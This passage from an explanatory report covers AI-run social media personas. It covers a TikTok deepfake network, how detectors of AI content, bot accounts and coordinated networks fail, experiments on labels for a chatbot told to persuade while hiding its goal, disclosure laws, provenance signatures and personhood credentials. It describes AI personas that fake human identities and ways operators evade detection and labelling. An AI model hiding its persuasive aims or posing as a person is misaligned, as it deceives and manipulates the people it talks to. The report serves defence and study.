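That figure overstates the certainty in practice, because people copy captions from one another, mistakes included. A shared typo shows that two texts have a common origin, but other evidence is needed to show that the accounts have the same owner.

Some of that evidence came from the footage. In June, the American creator Ashley Hetherington had posted a TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October, Raven posted a video in which she seemed to discuss Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. The investigators compared the two videos frame by frame, using the correlation between pixel values, where 1 means identical. The median correlation was 0.90 for the hair and 0.84 for the eyes, but only 0.61 for the mouth. Raven's video reused 21 seconds of Hetherington's footage, looped forwards and backwards for 200 seconds, with the mouth changed to match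 the new words.

Another account posted six videos in eight days, all made from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. His head, eyes and shoulders moved the same way in all six, while his mouth moved differently. In one he said that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States.

Bridgman and colleagues inferred the operators' location from when they registered accounts and posted videos. Activity fell during the night in East and Southeast Asia and did not fit North American hours, so the investigators concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America. The timing could not identify a country, because it fits every place in the same time zones. The only clue to the country was that some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. The network's purpose is also unknown, since it had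 no visible way to make money.

All the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before the report came out. By 13 November, TikTok said it had taken down accounts linked to the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). By then the network had been running for about 14 weeks and had grown from three active accounts to 157, which together posted 108 videos a day. TikTok's AI label had flagged only 4 percent of the videos built on real creators' footage, and none of the network's videos disclosed that they used AI.

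The investigators used the content of the videos, the records of individual accounts and the similarities across the network. Detection research works at the same three levels, and the errors differ at each level.

### Content: whether an AI made the post

A content detector estimates whether an AI system produced a text, picture or video. To test a text detector, researchers usually collect equal numbers of AI and human posts, train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on some of them and measure how accurately it sorts the rest. An accuracy of 50 percent would be no better than guessing. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used this method on social media replies and found differences that *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) describes as persistent, especially in emotion and style. *Next Reply Prediction X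 Dataset* (2026) found that AI-written posts can look plausible one at a time and still show consistent language patterns in bulk.

A platform has to judge individual posts without wrongly accusing many real people. *When Detection Fails* (2025) set its detectors to wrongly flag 1 percent of human tweets, then measured the share of AI-written tweets they caught. For tweets from one small, freely available model, the strongest detector caught between 69 and 99 percent, depending on the model's instructions. The other seven caught between 2 and 22 percent. These conditions favoured the detectors, and a platform does not know which model wrote a post.

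Detectors often wrongly flag more than 1 percent of human-written text as AI-written. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which a detector misclassified up to 8 percent of genuine research abstracts. It also cites evidence that such mistakes disproportionately affect non-native English speakers.

Platforms fail to label most AI-generated images and video. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169. TikTok labelled only those made with its own tool, which may explain why it missed so many of the stolen faces. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* examined 354 automated TikTok accounts whose mostly AI-made posts had 4.5 billion views, and found that TikTok had labelled less than 1.38 percent of this content. Science Feedback's *What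 our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found a visible label on 16.5 percent of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample.

Text detectors struggle with short posts, which contain little to measure. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence operations on Telegram, notes that detectors have limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages. Models also change, so a detector trained on last year's output may not recognise this year's. And many posts are drafted by a person and revised by a model, so neither "human" nor "AI" is an accurate label for them.

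Comparison with an original settled the Hetherington case and avoids most of these problems, but investigators can't use it when no original exists, as with a generated face that belongs to nobody.

### Accounts: whether a real person runs the profile

An account detector analyses a profile's behaviour over time, including how often it posts, how its following grows and who its contacts are. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) mentions a system whose accuracy exceeded 98 percent across several platforms.

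Results are much worse when the bots are new to the detector. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from an imitation social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread their message without being suspended. Over five days, participants reported the accounts they suspected. When the researchers pooled these reports, about 67 percent of the accounts identified as bots were bots, and the crowd missed almost half of the bots. One automated detector classed every account as a bot, so it did not distinguish bots from humans. Combining people's reports with automated predictions worked better than either alone.

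The experiment was small, since only 86 of the 225 participants used the site actively. Its bots were also far more common than on most platforms. With 80 bots among 305 accounts, someone who picked accounts at random as bots would have been right 26 percent of the time.

Account detectors fail mainly because they learn from bots already caught. *TeleTwin* cites a simulation called BotSim, in which detectors trained on traditional datasets lost accuracy on a botnet run by language models. Comparisons on identical data have also found little agreement among detectors about which accounts are bots, as La Gatta and colleagues note.

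Platforms know more than outside researchers about who is logging in, and some are good at stopping certain kinds of fake activity. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies strategic communications, tested how much bought engagement platforms would let through. Instagram let through more than three times the expected number of fake comments on adverts, while TikTok let through none. Yet TikTok's ability to block bought comments evidently didn't help it recognise the stolen faces, so a platform's record against one kind of fake activity is a poor guide to how well it will detect others.

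### How well people recognise an AI

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in groups of three on creative, ethical and analytical tasks, talking only by text. They were told only afterwards that some of their teammates were AI agents. They then judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure.

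| The teammate was | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent (685 judgments) | 217 | 358 | 110 |
| A human (887 judgments) | 245 | 495 | 147 |

Participants identified 31.7 percent of the AI agents and wrongly suspected 27.6 percent of the humans. This difference could be due to chance. Participants who knew more about AI did not do detectably better. They tended to suspect teammates who answered quickly, although speed was not a reliable sign of AI in groups of two humans and one AI.

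The conversations contained enough information to tell the AI from the humans. In those mixed groups, a statistical model identified the AI 95 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice. The model had advantages that a platform lacks, since it had learned from agents of the same design doing the same tasks, and each group was certain to contain exactly one AI. Still, the result shows that people overlooked evidence in the conversations.

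Participants' trust depended more on behavior than on whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the AI agents at 5.22 on average and in humans at 5.47. Agents that Yan and colleagues had instructed to be supportive scored 5.57, and those instructed to disagree scored 4.87. A persona that people can't identify as an AI may therefore earn as much trust as a person just by being pleasant, at least in the first few minutes.

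People did equally poorly or slightly better in other tests. In *When Detection Fails*, they correctly judged 54 to 61 percent of tweets. Readers in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recognised 67.3 percent of the human-written posts but only 43.0 percent of the AI-altered ones, because they tended to assume a human was writing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites recent studies of text, images and audio in which people did only slightly better than guessing.

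Training and working with others may help people spot fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members examine suspicious media together. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which three kinds of training each made people better at spotting generated faces. The forum members and the experiment's participants were already looking for fakes, whereas the followers of a fictional nurse have no particular reason to.

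### One million accounts

Even a good detector can flag more real people than personas, because real people far outnumber them. Suppose 1 percent of a platform's one million accounts are synthetic, and its detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones. It would flag 9,900 real accounts and 9,000 synthetic ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
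| Synthetic accounts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Real accounts | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

9,000 / (9,000 + 9,900) ≈ 48 percent

A platform that deleted every flagged account would remove 9,000 AI-run personas and the accounts of 9,900 real people. Checking all 18,900 accounts for five minutes each would take staff 1,575 hours, and they would need a way to tell the personas from the people.

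This is why a headline accuracy above 98 percent can mean little. The detector in the table classifies about 98.9 percent of all accounts correctly, while one that never flagged any account would get about 99 percent right.

Researchers often test detectors on samples in which half the accounts are fake, which hides how common false flags would be where fake accounts are rare. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes one widely used dataset of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT and 1,140 genuine accounts. On that sample, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts would make 1,026 correct flags and about 11 false ones, so about 99% of its flags would be correct.

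The result depends most on how rare the personas are and how often the detector wrongly flags real people. If only 0.1 percent of accounts were synthetic, the detector would make 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so 92 percent of its flags would be wrong. Catching every persona in the original example would add only 1,000 correct flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help far more, leaving 990 false flags and making nine in ten flags correct. At the 8 percent error rate found with research abstracts, the detector would wrongly flag 79,200 people.

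Human suspicion is the least accurate of these methods. If people reported accounts as accurately as participants in the study by Yan and colleagues judged their teammates, they would report 3,170 personas and 273,240 real people. A report would raise the chance that an account was synthetic from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

A second detector can filter out most of the first one's false positives if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Suppose the platform runs such a detector, with the same error rates, on the 18,900 flagged accounts. It would confirm 8,100 of the synthetic accounts and only 99 of the real ones. But if both detectors mistake non-native speakers' prose for AI text, they would flag many of the same people. The platform would then be more confident that those accounts were synthetic without having better evidence.

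### Networks: whether accounts are secretly working together

Coordination analysis compares accounts with one another, which can reveal a campaign that is hidden when they are examined one by one. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that the method assumes genuine users usually behave at least somewhat distinctively. For example, the 1,140 ChatGPT-using bots could appear normal individually, but they followed one another in dense clusters, amplified each other's posts and behaved alike.

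Analysts typically start with a map that connects accounts to the things they posted, such as links, hashtags or phrases. They then connect two accounts directly if they have unusually much in common. One simple measure divides the number of items that both accounts posted by the number that either did. If two accounts post 20 links each and 15 are the same, they have posted 25 different links between them, and their similarity is

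15 / 25 = 0.60

Two accounts with only one link in common would score 1/39, or about 0.03. Rare items should count for more than common ones, because many unrelated people may share the same front-page story. Timing is also evidence. ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) describes accounts that had similarly patterned names and posted in bursts, which suggested central management. It also describes at least 40 Chinese-language clips in which different AI-generated narrators read identical scripts about Singapore.

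Because coordinated pairs of accounts are rare, false matches can outnumber real ones here too. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If chance made just one unrelated pair in a million look coordinated, the analysis would produce about 500,000 false links. Analysts therefore look for clusters of accounts connected by several signals, as in the Stolen Faces case, where format, wording, mistakes and footage all matched.

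Reliable error rates for this level are hard to establish because investigators do not know how many covert networks they have missed on a real platform. *TeleTwin* simulates Telegram discussions during a crisis, so researchers know which channels are coordinated and can check a method's answers. A simulation can only include tactics its designers thought of, so success in it is encouraging but does not guarantee success on a real platform.

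Network detection flags some people who act alike for honest reasons and misses some AI-run personas. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Fans of a singer post the same hashtag at the same minute, and members of a union copy the same letter. Network detection may miss more personas because language models make identical text, the easiest signal to find, much less necessary. It cannot detect a persona that works alone.

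### Why AI use is a poor target

Many honest people now use AI to write. The LinkedIn posts that readers failed to recognise came from the ordinary practice of asking a model to refine a draft. TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion AI videos by July 2026, according to ISPR. If a platform treated every sign of AI as a sign of deceit, most of the people it accused would have used AI only for harmless tasks such as tidying their grammar. The 1 percent in the million-account example would also be wrong, because surely far more accounts use AI than are synthetic personas.

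Searching for AI would also miss some deceptive accounts. In *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) found 20 YouTube channels promoting Alberta's secession with a mix of AI voices, avatars and hired actors. The speakers often presented themselves as Albertans, but they mispronounced words and misunderstood the politics they were discussing. A detector that checked only for AI-generated faces and voices would have missed the actors, but a listener from Alberta might have noticed their mistakes.

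| Account | AI-made content | False identity | Hidden coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real nurse who has AI polish her posts | Yes | No | No |
| One AI-run persona who claims to be a nurse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hired actors reading for a network of false local channels | Perhaps the script | Yes | Yes |
| Union members who openly post the same letter | No | No | No |

False identity and hidden coordination distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones, but AI use does not. They are also more closely tied than AI use to what misleads people. Readers who see posts from five accounts run by the same person overestimate how many people agree, whether AI or a person wrote the posts.

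Coordination and false identity both have drawbacks as detection targets. Coordination is deceptive only when it is hidden, and an algorithm that measures similarity cannot tell whether a group has been open about its organisation. Exposing a false identity often takes manual checks, such as calling a supposed employer, which are slow and raise a privacy problem because they also put people who use pseudonyms for good reasons under suspicion. It is better to look for personas like the fictional nurse, who invents a career and asks readers to rely on it, than for anonymous whistleblowers who conceal their names, but a platform usually cannot tell them apart without some proof of who is behind the account.

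### What researchers can see

Outsiders found the Stolen Faces network using public posts and account details. Platforms also hold evidence that would directly resolve many of the outsiders' questions, such as which accounts share a device or log-in, but researchers can seldom check how thoroughly companies use it. NATO StratCom COE describes the platforms' reporting on transparency and enforcement as inconsistent.

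After violence accompanied protests in autumn 2026, the French authorities considered suspending TikTok, partly on the argument that AI or foreign interference had amplified the unrest. *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), from CEPREMAP, an economics research centre in Paris, examined 4.5 million comments and almost a million public videos with 16 billion views. It found no sign of major artificial amplification. Identical messages posted at the same time, a standard sign of coordination, were rare, according to the project's website (*TikTok a-t-il alimenté les violences de l'automne 2026 ?*, 2026).

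This negative result is useful because it is easy to blame bots for opinions one dislikes. But CEPREMAP could see only what people posted, not what TikTok showed each user, and it says it cannot rule out effects in private messages or personalised recommendations. Some of the most trusted personas operate in private conversations, including those on dating apps and the false activist who wrote to his contacts on Telegram.

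While the researchers press platforms for better access, they are also collecting data from the public. Adults in France can donate their TikTok or Instagram viewing histories through a secure site at the University of Zurich, whose researchers had earlier run the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView. Unlike the users in that experiment, the donors know what they are contributing to. Their histories would show how often each person came across a given network, a figure missing from nearly every reported operation. But the donors are volunteers, and may not have watched the same things as everyone else.

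TikTok has begun to offer some detection tools. One lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). It could help creators in Hetherington's position if their accounts are large enough to qualify. It doesn't help against an invented face, since there is no real person to report it. A second tool lets the public check whether a video is AI-made, but NetNewsLedger's *TikTok rolls out likeness alerts and an AI-content checker* (2026) notes that it covers content made with TikTok's own AI tools. A video made with other software could pass the check, and a viewer might take that as a sign that the person on screen is real.

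## Disclosure labels and proof of identity

Because detectors miss many personas and wrongly flag real people, lawmakers have tried to make operators disclose their AI systems. Such a label can reduce a persona's influence only if people learn something new from it. Other measures would let honest users prove where a picture came from or that a human runs an account.

### An AI label compared with a warning about intent

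In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade people with facts without telling them that this was its goal. All participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot.

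One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first spent at least ten seconds on a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and explained that their partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and it named the position the chatbot would argue for. The card also quoted the instructions and mentioned the order to conceal the goal. The researchers did not tell the chatbot which group anyone was in, so it could not adapt.

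| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers found that the AI label made a difference of 0.06 points (90 percent interval −1.97 to 2.08). This result passed an equivalence test with a 3.7-point limit that they had set in advance. Disclosing the intent as well cut the shift by about half, or 6.83 points, compared with the label alone (95 percent interval 4.40 to 9.26).

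The effect was probably larger among people who took the warning in. In the third group, 79.1 percent remembered the disclosure of intent, while 1.4 percent of the second group remembered one they had never seen. The warning therefore raised recall by 77.7 percentage points. If it affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them, starting from a slightly different overall estimate of 6.66 points, was

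6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.6 points

### Why the AI label made no difference

Almost everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI. In the group with no label, 98 percent said so afterwards, and 29.5 percent remembered a label that had never appeared. The label had something to teach only about 2 percent of people. Even if it had made the chatbot completely unpersuasive to them, the average shift would have fallen by only

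0.02 × 12.6 ≈ 0.25 points

An experiment of this size could not have detected that.

The null result may therefore not apply to a persona that people take for a human. Someone who has followed a fictional nurse for a year would learn from an AI label that she has no patients, no colleagues and no training. The experiments in which people believed they had a human partner are a better guide to that situation, and their results don't rule out a loss of 20 to 30 percent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also leave open whether labels help in social media feeds, where users may not know who or what produced a post.

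### Persuasion knowledge as a defence

The warning about intent probably worked by increasing persuasion knowledge, or awareness of attempts to persuade. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.71 points higher with the warning than with the AI label alone. The label alone did not raise it. People who read the warning also silently argued more with the chatbot, and 15.5 percent openly disagreed with it at least once in their messages, compared with 7.5 percent of those who saw only the label. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not detectably angrier. This looks more like scrutiny of the arguments than an irritated refusal to listen.

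That explanation is open to some doubt because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion knowledge after measuring opinions. People who stayed unconvinced for other reasons may have concluded afterwards that they had seen through the chatbot.

In the marketing studies, by contrast, disclosing a brand's payment had almost no link with people's attitudes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that a disclosure changes people's responses when it tells them about an intention they had not recognised. Followers can usually guess that a creator holding up a shampoo is being paid. Participants in the chat experiment already knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, so they must have reacted to something more specific, such as the position the chatbot had to defend or the order to hide its goal. The experiment tested all these details together. If the order to hide the goal caused most of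 the reaction, an honest campaign would lose less than half of its effect by disclosing its aims.

A comparable warning for a synthetic persona would name the operator and the aim, such as a trade association running the account to build support for a tariff. The warning would be useful only if it were true, and an operator could falsely report a harmless purpose. It might also become less effective after people had seen it hundreds of times. In the experiment, people who were warned stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the others, but everyone had to complete two rounds first. A persona's follower could leave at any time, which would protect them more than arguing would.

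### How people judge AI-run outreach

A persona that people recognise as artificial can damage whoever is behind it, even if its arguments still persuade. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Each then read about a campaign on the opposing side that planned to use either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, either to inform people or to persuade them. The table shows how changing the messenger or the aim affected ratings on a seven-point scale.

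| Rating | AI instead of human, US / UK | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 |
| Threat to freedom | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Avoiding future campaign contact | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
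| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.40 |

When an organisation used an AI for outreach, people in both countries found the outreach less acceptable and trusted the organisation less, each by about 0.4 SD. They were no less willing to take part, perhaps because few wanted to talk to an opposing campaign anyway. A campaign that counted only conversations would therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

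Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to object to persuasion more strongly when an AI was doing it. In the United States, the objections to persuasion and to AI just added up. In the United Kingdom, they partly overlapped, so on four of the six ratings the combination was less damaging than the two effects added together.

When a persona is exposed, its followers learn that it was an AI, that somebody wanted to persuade them, and that somebody lied to them. People in this experiment disliked the first two. The experiment described only open outreach, so it did not measure the reaction to a lie, which could be much stronger. But its campaigns always argued against the participants' views, while a persona's followers often agree with it and may be more forgiving.

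People also need to know which organisation runs a covert persona before they can think less of that organisation. If the operator stays anonymous, followers may instead blame the cause the persona promoted, including supporters who had no part in the deception. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say it is an open question whether blame transfers from a campaign to its cause. If it does, an operator could harm a movement by running clumsy personas that support it and letting someone catch them.

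### When people learn the truth afterwards

Participants in the chat experiment saw the warning first, so they could question the chatbot's claims as they read them. Followers of an unmasked persona get the warning after months of posts, so they would have to remember which of their opinions came from the persona and then reconsider them.

Neither of these experiments tested whether exposure undoes earlier persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all participants that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade, but only after collecting the final ratings. Asking for another rating after the explanation, and one more a month later, would have shown how much of the 12.6-point shift remained.

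The closest evidence is still the research on the sleeper effect, which suggests that the effect of exposing a persona could partly fade within weeks. Exposure would also be more useful if it identified which of the persona's claims relied on invented experience, because followers may not work this out themselves.

### What the law requires

Most disclosure rules cover particular kinds of personas and leave others out.

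| Rule | Main requirement | A persona it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, direct interaction | AI systems must tell people that they are AI | One whose messages a human checks and sends |
| EU AI Act, published content | Professional users must label realistic fake people and unreviewed AI text on public issues | One that somebody runs as a hobby |
| EU political advertising rules | Political adverts must carry a label and name who paid | One whose operator posts for free and hides the sponsor |
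| California's bot law | Bots must not deceive people to make a sale or influence a vote | One that argues about vaccines outside an election |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Sellers must disclose artificial performers in adverts | A political commentator |
| US federal rule on reviews | Businesses must not use testimonials from people who do not exist | One that promotes only an opinion |

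Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets the broadest duties. The European Commission interprets them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines list social media bots and AI companions among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, which would give people part of the information that made the warning about intent effective.

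The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles "existing" people, places or events. The European Commission reads this as covering anyone who could plausibly exist, so a generated nurse's face would need a label even if it belonged to no real person. Its examples include a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product. Published AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label too, unless a human has checked its substance and a person or company takes responsibility for it. The French agency's fake newsrooms could have used that exemption only by checking the facts in every article and naming a real person or company responsible for it.

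Some of the exceptions are wide. A private individual who makes deep fakes for social media without earning a regular income from them does not have to label them. The duty to identify an AI in conversation does not apply if a human properly reviews and sends its messages, and this exception may cover some of the paid workers on the Chinese studio's dating apps. The Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so a new covert experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might be exempt from the labelling duty, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

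The EU's rules on political advertising come closer to requiring disclosure of intent. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an advert must show who paid for it, what it cost and any audience the sponsor targeted. These rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, wherever the sponsor is based (Osborne Clarke, 2025). In October 2026 the Commission launched a pilot of a public archive of online political adverts. But the duty to label an advert depends on a contract between the publisher and a sponsor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising*. A persona that posts through an ordinary account has no such contract with the platform.

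California's bot law, in force since July 2019, defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The law applies only to users who intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and thereby make a sale or influence a vote, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. A clear disclosure removes the liability. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) records that a bill to widen the law stalled in committee in August 2025.

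New York's disclosure law has applied since 9 June 2026. Using an artificial performer in an advert is enough to trigger it, even if the advert isn't misleading, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). The performer must look human but not like any identifiable person, as McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* explains, so the law covers invented people and leaves impersonation to other laws. Penalties are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”*. Hilfer (2026), in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, warns that a presidential executive order has made it unclear whether federal law will override state laws like this one.

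In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against reviews and testimonials attributed to people who do not exist, including AI-generated ones. Under its endorsement guides, paid endorsers should disclose the payment even if they only appear to be people. These rules protect customers, so they rarely apply to a persona that sells nothing.

Platforms have fewer duties than operators. The EU's AI Act does not require a platform that only hosts other people's AI content to label it, though the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to keep existing labels. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deceptive content among the steps that very large platforms may take against serious risks. California exempts platforms from its bot law, but ungovr, a website that tracks AI rules, lists new duties for hosting platforms from January 2027. For now, much depends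 on platforms' own policies, such as Instagram's label for AI-generated profiles, and on how well they enforce them. Nearly all of the Stolen Faces videos lacked TikTok's label.

### Operators who ignore the rules

An Iranian agency posing as an Ohio resident will not add a label that reveals the deception. The EU AI Act's disclosure duties cover open-source systems, so using a downloadable model does not exempt the agency. Being abroad does not exempt it either if it expects Europeans to see the results. But a regulator can act only after somebody has found the persona and traced it to an operator it can reach.

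Even then, the penalty may be small. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. An influence agency with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000, which it could treat as a business expense.

Honest labelling may also make covert personas more believable. In an invented feed of 1,000 posts, AI systems wrote 200, and honest users have labelled 150 of those. Readers then see 850 posts without a label, of which AI systems wrote 50:

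50 / 850 ≈ 6 percent

Before labelling, 20 percent of the posts came from an AI. Readers who now assume that a human wrote any unlabelled post will be right most of the time, but the 50 unlabelled AI posts come disproportionately from people with something to hide.

Labelling rules have more force against companies that need app stores, advertisers or a good reputation. They could also help platforms act faster, because a platform can remove a persona that breaks them without first proving that its posts are false or that it belongs to a network.

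### Proving where a picture came from

Content provenance is a record of how a file was made and edited. In the widely used C2PA standard, which technology and media companies developed together, it works like this:

1. A camera or an AI image generator calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does.
2. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the tool, then signs the record with a secret digital key.
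3. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If both fit, nobody has altered the picture or its record since the signing.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one, so viewers can follow the picture's history.

If Ashley Hetherington had digitally signed her original TikTok video, anyone could have confirmed that it came first. The copy with the altered mouth could not have carried her valid signature, but it didn't need one, because people are used to watching unsigned videos. Taking a screenshot or saving a file in another format can also remove a signature. As long as most honest files lack signatures, a missing one is not evidence of deceit.

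A watermark is harder to lose because the AI system embeds it in the picture itself, as a pattern too faint to notice. The AI Act requires AI companies to mark their systems' output in a way that software can read, and gives them until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market. Viewers can't see the mark without a tool, so it doesn't replace the visible label. Operators who run their own models can switch the watermark off, and text has fewer places to hide one, especially in a short post.

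Even a perfect record would leave out much of what makes a persona deceptive. The ghost creators' videos showed real men in real kitchens, so a camera could have given them a valid signature. The signature would confirm that somebody filmed the actors, but viewers might wrongly take it as evidence that the opinions were their own.

### Proving that there is a person behind an account

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, examine tools that would let people show that they are real without giving up their privacy. The researchers come from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford University and other institutions. A system of this kind could work as follows:

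1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials.
2. The person's phone creates a long secret number. The issuer signs it in a scrambled form, without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a number that the issuer has signed. A technique called a zero-knowledge proof makes this possible without revealing the number or the person's name.
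4. The phone combines the number with the site's name to produce a tag:

tag = hash(secret number, site name)

A person always gets the same tag on a given site, so the site can limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned. The person's tag is different on each site, so sites can't use it to match up their users.

Requiring each account to have a credential from a different person would make large networks much harder to build. The Turkish company's 1,000 fake accounts for Malaysia would have needed credentials from 1,000 people. Agreement would also be harder to fake, because one person could no longer open ten accounts with ten email addresses.

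However, the operator could rent people's credentials. If each cost $20, a thousand would cost $20,000, and the operator would have to replace any that the platform banned. Defenders of credentials can reply that a ban would also shut the owners out of the site, so they would refuse or charge more. Issuers could also make credentials expire, which would force operators to keep paying. These obstacles would hinder networks more than an operator patiently running a single persona, for whom $20 is trivial. A credential's owner could also let an AI system write every post, since the credential proves only that a person obtained it.

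Privacy is a more serious objection. People who criticise their government may fear any system that begins at a passport office. The design addresses part of this concern: the issuer never sees the secret number, so it could not use it to match a tag to a name, even if it shared its records with the website. But internet addresses and writing style can still identify people, and most users have no way to check that the software works as promised. An issuer that used eye scans or fingerprints would also hold data that people cannot change after a leak.

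Some real people, such as refugees without papers or people without a suitable phone, could not get a credential. If the earlier platform with 990,000 real accounts required credentials and 5 percent of real users could not get one, it would exclude 49,500 people, compared with the 9,900 accounts the detector wrongly flagged. The platform could instead make credentials optional and show a badge on accounts that have one, but accounts without a badge might then get less attention. Having several issuers would also help, but it would weaken the limit on how many accounts each person can run. If five issuers each gave everyone a credential, the network of 1,000 accounts would need only 200 people.

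Governments that run influence operations could issue credentials for people who do not exist. Platforms would have to decide which issuers to trust, and refusing all of a country's credentials would also exclude its ordinary citizens.

Even a trustworthy credential would not show that the fictional nurse is a nurse. A nursing register could sign a statement that its holder is licensed, which a real nurse could use to prove her licence without giving her name. This would verify the claim that gives her authority, and it would matter less whether an AI had helped to write her posts. But no register can confirm that someone survived abuse or saw wrongdoing at work. If readers came to expect certificates, such people would find it harder to be believed.
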